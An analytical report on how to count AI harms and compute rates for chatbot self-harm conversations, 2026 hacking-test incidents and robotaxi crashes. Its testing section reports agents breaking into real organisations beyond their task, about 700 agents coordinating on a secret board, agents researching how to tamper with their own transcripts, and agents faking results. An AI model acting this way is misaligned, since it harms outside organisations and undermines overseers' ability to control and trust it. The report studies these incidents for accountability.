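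Counting entries instead of harms prevents this, but it gives *Incident 1253* the same weight as the entry on Adam Raine. Raine, a 16-year-old, reportedly died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, according to the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation*. It would be better to count cases like his separately and use company statistics as data on exposure.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's automated monitor and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. They removed bundled entries by hand. Without the duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, with a combined harm count of five.

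### Estimating exposure and harm

The databases miss almost all conversations of this kind, so Mengesha and colleagues built their main estimates from proxies, the second tier of evidence.

The exposure estimate starts with ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States, about 18% of its total, and divides by OpenAI's share of web traffic to AI chatbots. This gives about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. The estimate assumes that 0.15% of users had a relevant conversation each week, and applies that rate to every platform throughout both years. The result is about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

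The paper estimates harms by multiplying the number of those conversations each month by the share in which the chatbot responded badly. It infers from OpenAI's published test results that this share was 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million harms in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
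| Harm (bad responses) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating", with medium confidence. The 4 million figure shouldn't be quoted as a number of people harmed, because someone who has such a conversation every week adds 52 to the year's exposure, and OpenAI counts any response that doesn't fully meet its standards as a failure in its tests.

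Harm here is exposure multiplied by an assumed share, so errors in exposure mostly cancel when harm is divided by exposure. If only 0.075% of users had relevant conversations in 2024, exposure would have risen sixfold instead of threefold, but harm per exposure would still have fallen by 44%. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results.

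For those tests, OpenAI chose conversations that were especially likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If the real share of bad responses was a tenth of the tested share in both years, estimated harm would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the trend would be the same. The trend would be weaker if newer models improved less in ordinary conversations than in the hardest ones.

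OpenAI's other figures give some idea of how much this could matter. Clinicians who graded responses to difficult self-harm conversations found 52% fewer bad ones from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The shares that Mengesha and colleagues use, 60% and then 8%, imply a reduction of 87%. If the reduction was 52% from August 2025 onwards and the number of users grew steadily through the year, harm per exposure fell by only about 30%. But OpenAI also estimates that bad responses fell by 65% as it rolled out the update and other safeguards, close to the 60% drop implied by a fall from 20% to 8%.

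The estimate also uses ChatGPT's results for every chatbot. This is a bigger weakness in 2025 because OpenAI's share of users had fallen from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. If other companies' chatbots had a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 and still responded badly in 60% of them, the overall share of bad responses would be 42% instead of 33%. That would still be an improvement on 2024, but it would come entirely from OpenAI.

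### How certain the classification is

Mengesha and colleagues use a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. For each of the four estimates (harm and exposure in each year), the researcher chooses an uncertainty factor *u*. The simulation then draws values from a log-normal distribution:

value = estimate × *e*^(*σZ*), where *σ* = ln(*u*) / 1.96

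Here *Z* is a standard normal random number. With *u* = 2, 95% of the draws lie between half and twice the estimate. The study sets *u* to 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, so harm in 2025 ranges from 2 to 8 million and exposure from 8 to 18 million. These factors are rough judgements.

Each draw gets one of the four trajectories, or is unclassifiable if exposure or harm per exposure changes by less than about 5%. An incident database can also set a minimum for harm, since the true number of cases can't be lower than the number of genuine recorded ones. The minimum hardly matters in this study, because even 110,025 is under 3% of 4 million.

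With these inputs, about 82% of draws are "mitigating" and 14% are "escalating". The method then reduces the classifiable total because the draws disagree. Exposure rises in nearly every draw, so the total is roughly 82% minus 14%, or 68%, which the method splits between the two trajectories in proportion to their shares of the draws. The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable. Most of the unclassifiable share comes from the adjustment, so it isn't the probability that nothing changed. Before the adjustment, the 95% range for the change in harm per exposure runs from a fall of 82% to a rise of 73%.

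The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, even though Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm from exposure. If their exposure estimate for 2025 is 20% too high, their harm estimate is also 20% too high. If the simulation let these shared errors cancel and kept the same uncertainty factors, "mitigating" would rise to about 80%. But neither version models the possibility that OpenAI's tests exaggerate the improvement in ordinary use, which is probably the bigger uncertainty.

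### Trends and levels

Mengesha and colleagues argue that poor data distorts trends less than levels, because a constant bias cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's. The arithmetic is correct. If a database records one in 1,000 harms in both years, its counts are far too low, but their ratio is right.

The argument fails if the reporting bias changes over time. Suppose the database records one of every 1,000 harms in 2024 and one of every 500 in 2025. A 44% fall in harm per exposure would then look like an 11% rise.

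Reporting of chatbot cases very likely changed between those years. PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny* describes a 2024 lawsuit against the maker of Character.AI over a 14-year-old's death, the Raine family's suit against OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits against OpenAI that November. Each new suit gives reporters something to cover and may lead other families to connect a death with a chatbot.

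Individual cases in the AI Incident Database tripled, from two in 2024 to six. If exposure also tripled and harm per exposure fell to 0.56 of its earlier level, the identity at the start of this section implies that the share of harms recorded rose about 1.8-fold. Chance alone could produce this increase in cases, since with only eight cases the true ratio between the years could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 30. The search procedure is supposed to abstain from reporting a trend when either year has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had only two.

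OpenAI cautions that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and tools keep changing. If it reported 0.10% next year, that might reflect fewer people in distress or a stricter detector. The trend argument depends on using the same measurement in both periods, which outsiders can't check from a percentage alone.

### Which denominator

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) argues that choosing a denominator is also a decision about responsibility. He came to the problem while advising the wider project on classifying AI incidents. His main example is healthcare, where the denominator could be all outputs of an AI system, all clinical decisions that used one, or all patient encounters in which one was active.

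A hypothetical hospital with 10 adverse outcomes, 100,000 AI outputs, 5,000 AI-assisted decisions and 1,000 patient encounters has a rate of 0.1 per 1,000 outputs, 2 per 1,000 decisions or 10 per 1,000 encounters. Dividing by outputs focuses attention on the model and its developer, while dividing by decisions also includes the clinician who acted on the model's advice. Santoro thinks hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if they logged them properly, but adds that even a good rate wouldn't show that AI caused the outcomes. That would require a comparison with care given without AI.

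The choice of denominator can reverse the result of the self-harm study. Harm fell by 44% per conversation about suicide or self-harm but rose by about two-thirds per US resident, because bad responses went from 2.4 million to 4 million while the population barely changed. With residents as the exposure, harm per exposure is rising and exposure is flat, which meets the condition for "escalating". It would be unclassifiable in the simulation, which discards flat trends. As with the choice between counts and rates, the better denominator depends on who is asking.

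Santoro also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, because an average can hide a worsening rate in one group. For chatbots the obvious division is age, since most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers. Suppose teenagers have a tenth of the relevant conversations, and the share of bad responses rises from 60% to 70% for them but falls from 60% to 30% for adults. The overall share still falls to 34%, almost exactly what the study found.

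### Comparing two developers

The same division could give a rate for each of two developers in one year, but reporting bias would cancel out of the comparison only if it were equal for both. The argument for trends doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the bias stays the same from year to year. Comparing the companies' trends would avoid some of this problem, but it would show which company had improved more, and that company could still be the more dangerous one.

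For a comparison of levels, each developer would have to publish at least:

- the number of conversations in the period, by country and age group
- the number in which the user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, with the error rates of the system that detects them
- the share of those conversations in which the chatbot responded badly, from a random sample of real use

Developers would have to use the same definitions for their rates to be comparable. OpenAI reports signs of possible suicidal intent among 0.15% of weekly users but in only 0.05% of messages, even though the message figure also counts implicit indicators. A rival that reported only the message figure might therefore look three times safer than OpenAI even if its underlying rates were the same.

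The reported rate depends just as much on the detector. Suppose two developers each have a million users, 1,500 of whom express suicidal intent. The first developer's detector finds 1,350 of them and wrongly flags 900 other users, so the developer reports a rate of 0.225%. The second developer's detector finds 900 and wrongly flags 100, so that developer reports 0.10%.

The same reviewers should also grade both samples, because OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If one chatbot really responded badly in 5% of relevant conversations and another in 8%, reviewers would need to grade about 1,060 conversations from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

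According to Mengesha and colleagues, Google had released no data by May 2026 on how many Gemini users have conversations about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations on these subjects, but gives neither the starting rate nor a new estimate of how common such conversations are. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%.

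Outside testers can partly avoid the problem by giving every chatbot the same simulated users. In August 2026 the research group Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes responded poorly to creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Since exposure is controlled, differences in the results can't come from one company having more users or press coverage.

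Estimating a rate of harm from such results still requires knowing how often each kind of conversation happens. Suppose one chatbot fails in 2% of obvious crises and 20% of roleplays, and another fails in 5% and 10%. If obvious crises make up 90% of relevant conversations, the first chatbot is safer, with 3.8% failures against 5.5%. If they make up half, the second is safer, with 7.5% against 11%. Published test sets don't show how common each kind of conversation is. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* notes that the topics in OpenAI's own mental health benchmark don't reflect how often they come up in ChatGPT.

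Current laws won't supply the missing data. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires reports of some serious incidents but doesn't task any authority with combining and publishing them. The California and New York laws cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and don't require public disclosure.

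## The 2026 testing incidents: one set of events, several counts

AI companies measure how well their models can hack by having them attack practice targets. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that models under test had entered the systems of real organisations. How the companies rank depends on whether the builder of a score counts events, organisations, computer systems or agents (copies of a model that each work through a task on their own). This is true even though these cases should be easier to count than harmful conversations with chatbots, because testers keep logs of what the models did.

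The largest case was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it at OpenAI's offices with a colleague from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 700. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which are server processes.

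Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described incidents at three organisations, involving six test runs with one agent each. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident and a seventh run. Google has acknowledged three affected companies, and Meta has acknowledged one.

| Developer | Events | Organisations affected | Agents involved | Systems affected |
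|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face attack only) | 1 | 1 | about 700 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 4 | at least 3 | 7 | at least 15 |
| Google | – | 3 | – | – |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | – | – |

The dashes mark missing evidence, so anyone building a composite score shouldn't enter them as zeros. All 15 systems in Anthropic's count come from one incident, and its three organisations come from the first three incidents.

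Anthropic ranks worst by events and by organisations, though it ties with Google on organisations if the fourth incident is excluded. OpenAI ranks worst by systems and by agents, the latter by a factor of 100.

An index of only OpenAI and Anthropic would tie them if it weighted the columns equally. Under either min-max scaling or ranks, the worse company on each column would score 1 and the other 0. Each is worse on two columns, so both would score 0.5 overall. OpenAI would rank as riskier if the builder dropped the events column, and Anthropic would if the builder dropped the agents column instead.

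### What belongs in each column

After choosing a unit, the builder still has to decide what qualifies. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had also used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack. Including those services raises OpenAI's count of organisations from one to five, above Anthropic's three.

But Anthropic's count could vary by a similar amount. Anthropic counts only one owner of the 15 systems, a security company whose infrastructure the model later entered. If the other 14 systems each had a different owner, the broad definition would raise Anthropic's count from three to 17. Comparing OpenAI's broad figure with Anthropic's narrow one would rank OpenAI as worse, but the order when the broad definition is applied to both depends on who owned those 14 systems. The fourth incident adds more uncertainty because Anthropic's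 summary mentions "third parties" without a number.

The systems column depends just as much on definition. One of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it got into one company's application. If a scanned system counts as "affected", Anthropic has a total of over 9,000 and ranks worst in that column too. The two figures in the table aren't quite comparable either, because OpenAI's 41 are processes at a single company.

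A count of the agents can correctly include either the wider group or only those that joined the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents found one another on a secret message board and that roughly 700 ultimately joined the attack.

Events are hard to count because they have no natural boundary. Four of Anthropic's runs separately attacked the same organisation, and Anthropic counts them as one incident because they shared a target. OpenAI's 700 agents worked together, so counting their attack as one event is easier to justify. OpenAI also found that agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, during unrelated training work. It has no evidence of a link to the July attack, so the May activity could count as a separate event.

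Incident databases group the events in yet another way. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers the three organisations in Anthropic's case in a single entry. A builder who relied on that entry would count one event for Anthropic instead of three, and Anthropic would no longer lead the table.

None of the columns measures severity. In the case Anthropic considers its most serious, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. On this evidence, the Hugging Face attack was worse than any of Anthropic's incidents, but the events column counts it as one event and Anthropic's incidents as four.

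The incidents may also have shared a cause. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in test environments built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic identified the partner in the first three as Irregular, a security firm. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), an article for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports that Irregular's practice networks were online while it tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One contractor's mistake could therefore add to three developers' counts, and a developer that bought more tests from that contractor would have had more chances of an incident.

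### A test with known exposure

On 4 August, two outside testers disclosed further cases involving Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Its account is unusually useful for comparison because it gives the number of runs for both models.

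According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Both of Sol's actions were in one run, so Mythos 5's were in the other nine.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
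|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The 95% intervals are wide, from about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 and 0.1% to 15% for Sol. Mythos 5 took 17 out-of-bounds actions in its 43 runs, or 0.40 per run. Dividing those actions by all 122 runs, which include other models' runs, would understate its rate at 0.14.

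Counting actions is a poor way to judge whether the two models really differ, because one decision can produce several actions. An agent that decides to deceive someone may create an account, send a message and then edit what it wrote, which counts as three. AISI says the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and most came from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

Treating the actions as independent exaggerates the evidence. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour, the probability of Mythos 5 accounting for at least 17 of 19 independent actions would be about 0.2%. If runs are counted instead, the probability of it accounting for at least nine of the 10 is about 1.7%, or about ten times as high.

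The runs weren't fully independent either, because some agents found and used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left in public. If six of Mythos 5's nine runs went wrong only for this reason, that leaves three independent runs for Mythos 5 and one for Sol. Chance alone would produce a split at least that unfavourable to Mythos 5 about 39% of the time.

A fault in the test may also explain part of the gap. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means. If Mythos 5 had more of these runs than Sol, the comparison was unfair to Mythos 5. But the faulty prompts don't explain all of the behaviour, since AISI also saw it in some runs with correct instructions.

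Anthropic's own experiments make it more likely that the high rate for Mythos 5 is real. In a simulated version of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The gap between these Anthropic models shows how much a developer's rate depends on which model a tester uses. OpenAI's models also differ. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Sol's single bad run in July is therefore weak evidence of how the company's next model will behave.

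The AI Incident Database's count omits all of this detail. Its *Incident 1633* (2026) covers all 19 actions and lists both Anthropic and OpenAI as developers, so each company's total rises by one. The entry names AISI as a deployer, so a count by deployer would not add the case to either company's total.

### Rates from the companies' own runs

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have obtained internet access and reported that six had led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate for Mythos 5 was about one in five, almost 5,000 times as high.

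Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Anthropic's denominator includes many models and many runs without internet access, while AISI deliberately gave every agent access. Anthropic also counted only runs in which a model gained access to an organisation's systems, whereas AISI counted attempts. The most serious attempts failed, so few or none of AISI's 19 actions would count under Anthropic's definition.

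A larger denominator can make a rate look negligible. Anthropic later widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases of similar severity. Dividing its seven runs by that number gives one in 69 million. The wider search is good evidence that Anthropic hasn't overlooked many serious cases, but most of those transcripts offered little opportunity for an incident, so they shouldn't be counted as exposure.

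For OpenAI, only a rough rate is possible. Wijk and colleagues write that the company launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack. If that means between 20,000 and 100,000, the 700 attackers were 0.7% to 3.5% of them. That is more than 100 times Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500, but OpenAI's rate covers only a set of experiments that went badly wrong, while Anthropic's also includes many runs that went well.

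Like AISI's 19 actions, the 700 agents' decisions to attack weren't independent, because the agents shared information and joined a common project. To learn how often such episodes occur, OpenAI would need to count comparable experiments in which agents could have coordinated but didn't.

### Who looked, and who told

The counts also depend on how each case came to light. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found evidence of the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

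OpenAI had an earlier sign of trouble on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signals. The victim's own detection did much to make the case public.

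Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

Scored by published events, OpenAI would have had one and Anthropic none on 22 July. By 31 July, OpenAI would still have had one and Anthropic would have had three. The order changed because Anthropic had read its own logs, not because its models had become more dangerous in those nine days.

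The first search missed the fourth incident, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the gap in August while assembling material for an independent investigation by METR. A company that searched less thoroughly would have counted three incidents, and one that never searched might have counted none.

A score that subtracts points for each published incident rewards companies for not looking for incidents. Suppose two developers each have four intrusions, and the victims notice one in four. The developer that searches its logs and publishes everything has a count of four. The other waits for victims or journalists to find out, so it has a count of one.

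Outside investigators face similar pressure. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could discourage developers from inviting researchers in after future incidents. They say this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and set the period they examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it formally began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. The period did not include the activity in May.

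A developer that searches its own records may not judge them impartially. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as intended. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Someone building a composite score might reasonably credit Anthropic for finding the cases and still want somebody else to grade their severity.

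On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency announced that AI companies had reported that their models entered Indian organisations' systems during tests. None of the organisations had detected the intrusions, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026). The agency named neither the companies nor the organisations, and some of the cases may already be in the published totals, so someone building a composite score can't add them to any developer's count.

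According to the same article, OpenAI apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian government website. Adding that case gives OpenAI two events and two organisations, still fewer than Anthropic in both columns.

### Would mandatory reporting fix the counts?

Defenders of incident-based scores can reply that the bias comes from voluntary disclosure. If every developer had to report incidents and submit to audits, a company couldn't improve its score by staying silent. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants something similar, with companies tracking incidents systematically and independent researchers leading or reviewing investigations of the worst ones. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

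The reply is right about audits. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was preparing records for an outside investigator. But a duty to report covers only what a company knows, so without a duty to search, a developer that keeps few logs could comply fully and still report nothing.

Current laws fall well short of this. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models ("models with systemic risk"), and Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models.

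| Law | What developers must report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with systemic-risk models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | Authorities in the country where the incident occurred | Usually 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
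| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents | A state office | 72 hours |

Many of the 2026 testing incidents may not meet these definitions. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. An intrusion into a company's database might or might not qualify. Article 73 is unlikely to apply, because a hacking test isn't normally a high-risk use under the Act.

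Under California's SB 53, a loss of control over a model is reportable if it causes death or injury, which none of these cases is known to have done. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents researched ways to tamper with their own transcripts, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face attack is reportable.

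None of these laws requires public disclosure of individual reports, so none produces public figures that can be compared across developers. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to summarise incidents each year from 2027, but the summaries will be anonymised and aggregated. They could show whether the industry's total is rising, but not whether OpenAI or Anthropic accounts for more of it.

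A law meant to support comparisons would have to define one unit to count, such as a test run that gains unauthorised access to an outside system. It would also have to require every developer to search its logs to the same standard and publish the number of runs searched, grouped by whether the agents had internet access and which safeguards were on. With those figures, readers could distinguish a company that found four cases in a thorough search from one that found one case because it barely looked.

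## Driverless cars: comparing companies when exposure is known

Driverless cars come closer than any other AI product to having a usable incident rate for each company. Santoro thinks most kinds of AI harm lack a workable denominator, but he writes that regulators can compare crash rates across driverless car companies because US companies must report crashes and miles are easy to count. However, no federal rule requires companies to report their miles, and Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the only operator that regularly publishes its driverless miles by city.

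### The federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has collected reports of these crashes since 2021 under a standing order. The order lists the manufacturers and operators that must report, and they can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day if they don't. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report certain crashes on public roads if its automated driving system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The company must therefore report such a crash even if the system switched off just before impact.

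The deadline depends on severity:

- Five days, if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle in the crash hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- The 15th of the next month for other crashes, if property damage probably exceeds $1,000. Smaller damage also counts if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

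NHTSA added the $1,000 threshold in June 2025. It mostly removes minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated car, so a company whose cars are often bumped while stopped could report fewer crashes without any change in its driving.

The order requires less reporting for driver-assistance systems, which need a human to watch the road. Companies don't have to report crashes involving these systems if the only result is property damage or a tow. Adding a company's driver-assistance crashes to its robotaxi crashes would therefore mix two reporting thresholds.

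NHTSA's page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* advises caution in comparing companies. Companies report only the crashes they know about, so one with better sensors and data links may report more. They also operate in different places, and the order doesn't require them to disclose fleet size or distance travelled.

Even counting crashes takes work. For *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) started with 3,773 filings and removed older versions of reports, duplicates, crashes in car parks and cases without confirmed automation, leaving 2,668 separate incidents.

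### Waymo's published rates

Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, using the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. Waymo draws its 95% intervals as error bars. The intervals here use the exact Poisson method, as Waymo does, and are calculated from the crash counts implied by its published percentages.

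| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |

An injury counts whether the person was in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot. For serious injuries, Waymo checks the police report. If it can't get the report in time, it marks the severity as unknown, so the count of three could rise.

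The human rates come from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Because drivers don't report every crash to the police, Waymo assumes 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the human injury rate to match. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%.

Location matters much more. The expected crashes in this table are the injury crashes human drivers would have had over Waymo's miles in each area.

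| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury rate | Human injury rate | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 180 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 553 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 167 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 68 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 56 |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles driven but 54% of the expected crashes. An operator with two injury crashes per million miles would be slightly worse than human drivers in Phoenix but 70% better in San Francisco. Comparing operators in different cities therefore requires dividing each one's crashes by the number expected on its roads, much as New York adjusted surgeons' results for how sick their patients were.

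Waymo also adjusts for where it drives within each area, since dense districts have more crashes. It can't adjust for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages. That could bias the comparison in either direction, depending on how many of Waymo's trips happen late at night, when human crash rates are higher.

### Who has checked the results

Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. The figures for 271.3 million miles come from an update on the company's website. Waymo publishes the mileage and the federal report numbers, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

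Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers, read the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified, including 64 involving driverless Waymos.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.0 to 1.6. That was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. The rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

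Insurance claims are a different kind of check because they don't depend on the federal reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the overall driving population. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features, the reduction was 90%. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so the research isn't fully independent of the company. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for mileage.

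In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative as saying nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human one. The IIHS study, published five months later, makes that position hard to defend for Waymo's average trip in the cities studied. But Zipper's word "equivalent" still matters, because a robotaxi often drives between customers with nobody inside to injure.

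Jang measured how empty cars affect injury rates across operators. In the more severe driverless crashes, someone was hurt in 44% of cases when the robotaxi had passengers and 14% when it was empty, compared with 66% in severe human crashes. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury share between automated and human crashes. Jang studied what happens once a crash has occurred, so the 42% figure doesn't apply to Waymo's overall safety advantage. But two operators with identical driving could have different injury rates because one runs more empty miles.

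### How one crash record became "eight times worse"

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with safety monitors in the cars. By January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Fortune divided these by an estimated 800,000 miles and compared the result with two rates for human drivers. The robotaxis' crash rate was about four times Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and about eight times a figure of one crash every 500,000 miles, attributed to NHTSA.

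The second comparison has two errors that inflate the robotaxis' relative rate. One crash every 500,000 miles is close to the national rate of police-reported crashes, 1.9 per million miles driven. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo points out that 5.9 million crashes in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles, so a typical vehicle was in 3.3 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles in crashes, so 3.3 is the right comparison. At that rate, 2.6 crashes would be expected over 800,000 miles, and Tesla had 14, about five times as many.

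The remaining error is that the 14 crashes include some too minor for most drivers to report. IIHS found that 22% of other operators' crashes were police-reportable. If the same share applied to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would be police-reportable, barely more than the 2.6 expected. That share may well be wrong for Tesla, but the claim that its robotaxis crashed eight times as often as people depended mostly on counting robotaxi and human crashes differently.

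### What blocks a comparison of operators

Tesla doesn't publish the detailed mileage that Waymo does, and IIHS could not calculate rates for Cruise, which had 50 police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, or Zoox, which had 10. Neither company published its driverless miles. A direct comparison with Waymo faces several obstacles:

- *Supervision.* Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 19 with a safety monitor and 24 without. Waymo's published rates cover only driverless miles.
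- *Remote driving.* Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote employee was steering, and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. It's debatable whether such a crash belongs in a record of the software's driving.
- *Labels.* Jang found that Waymo enters "None" as the driver for driverless trips, while Cruise enters a remote operator. Searching for "None" in the 2021 to 2024 data returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from everyone else.
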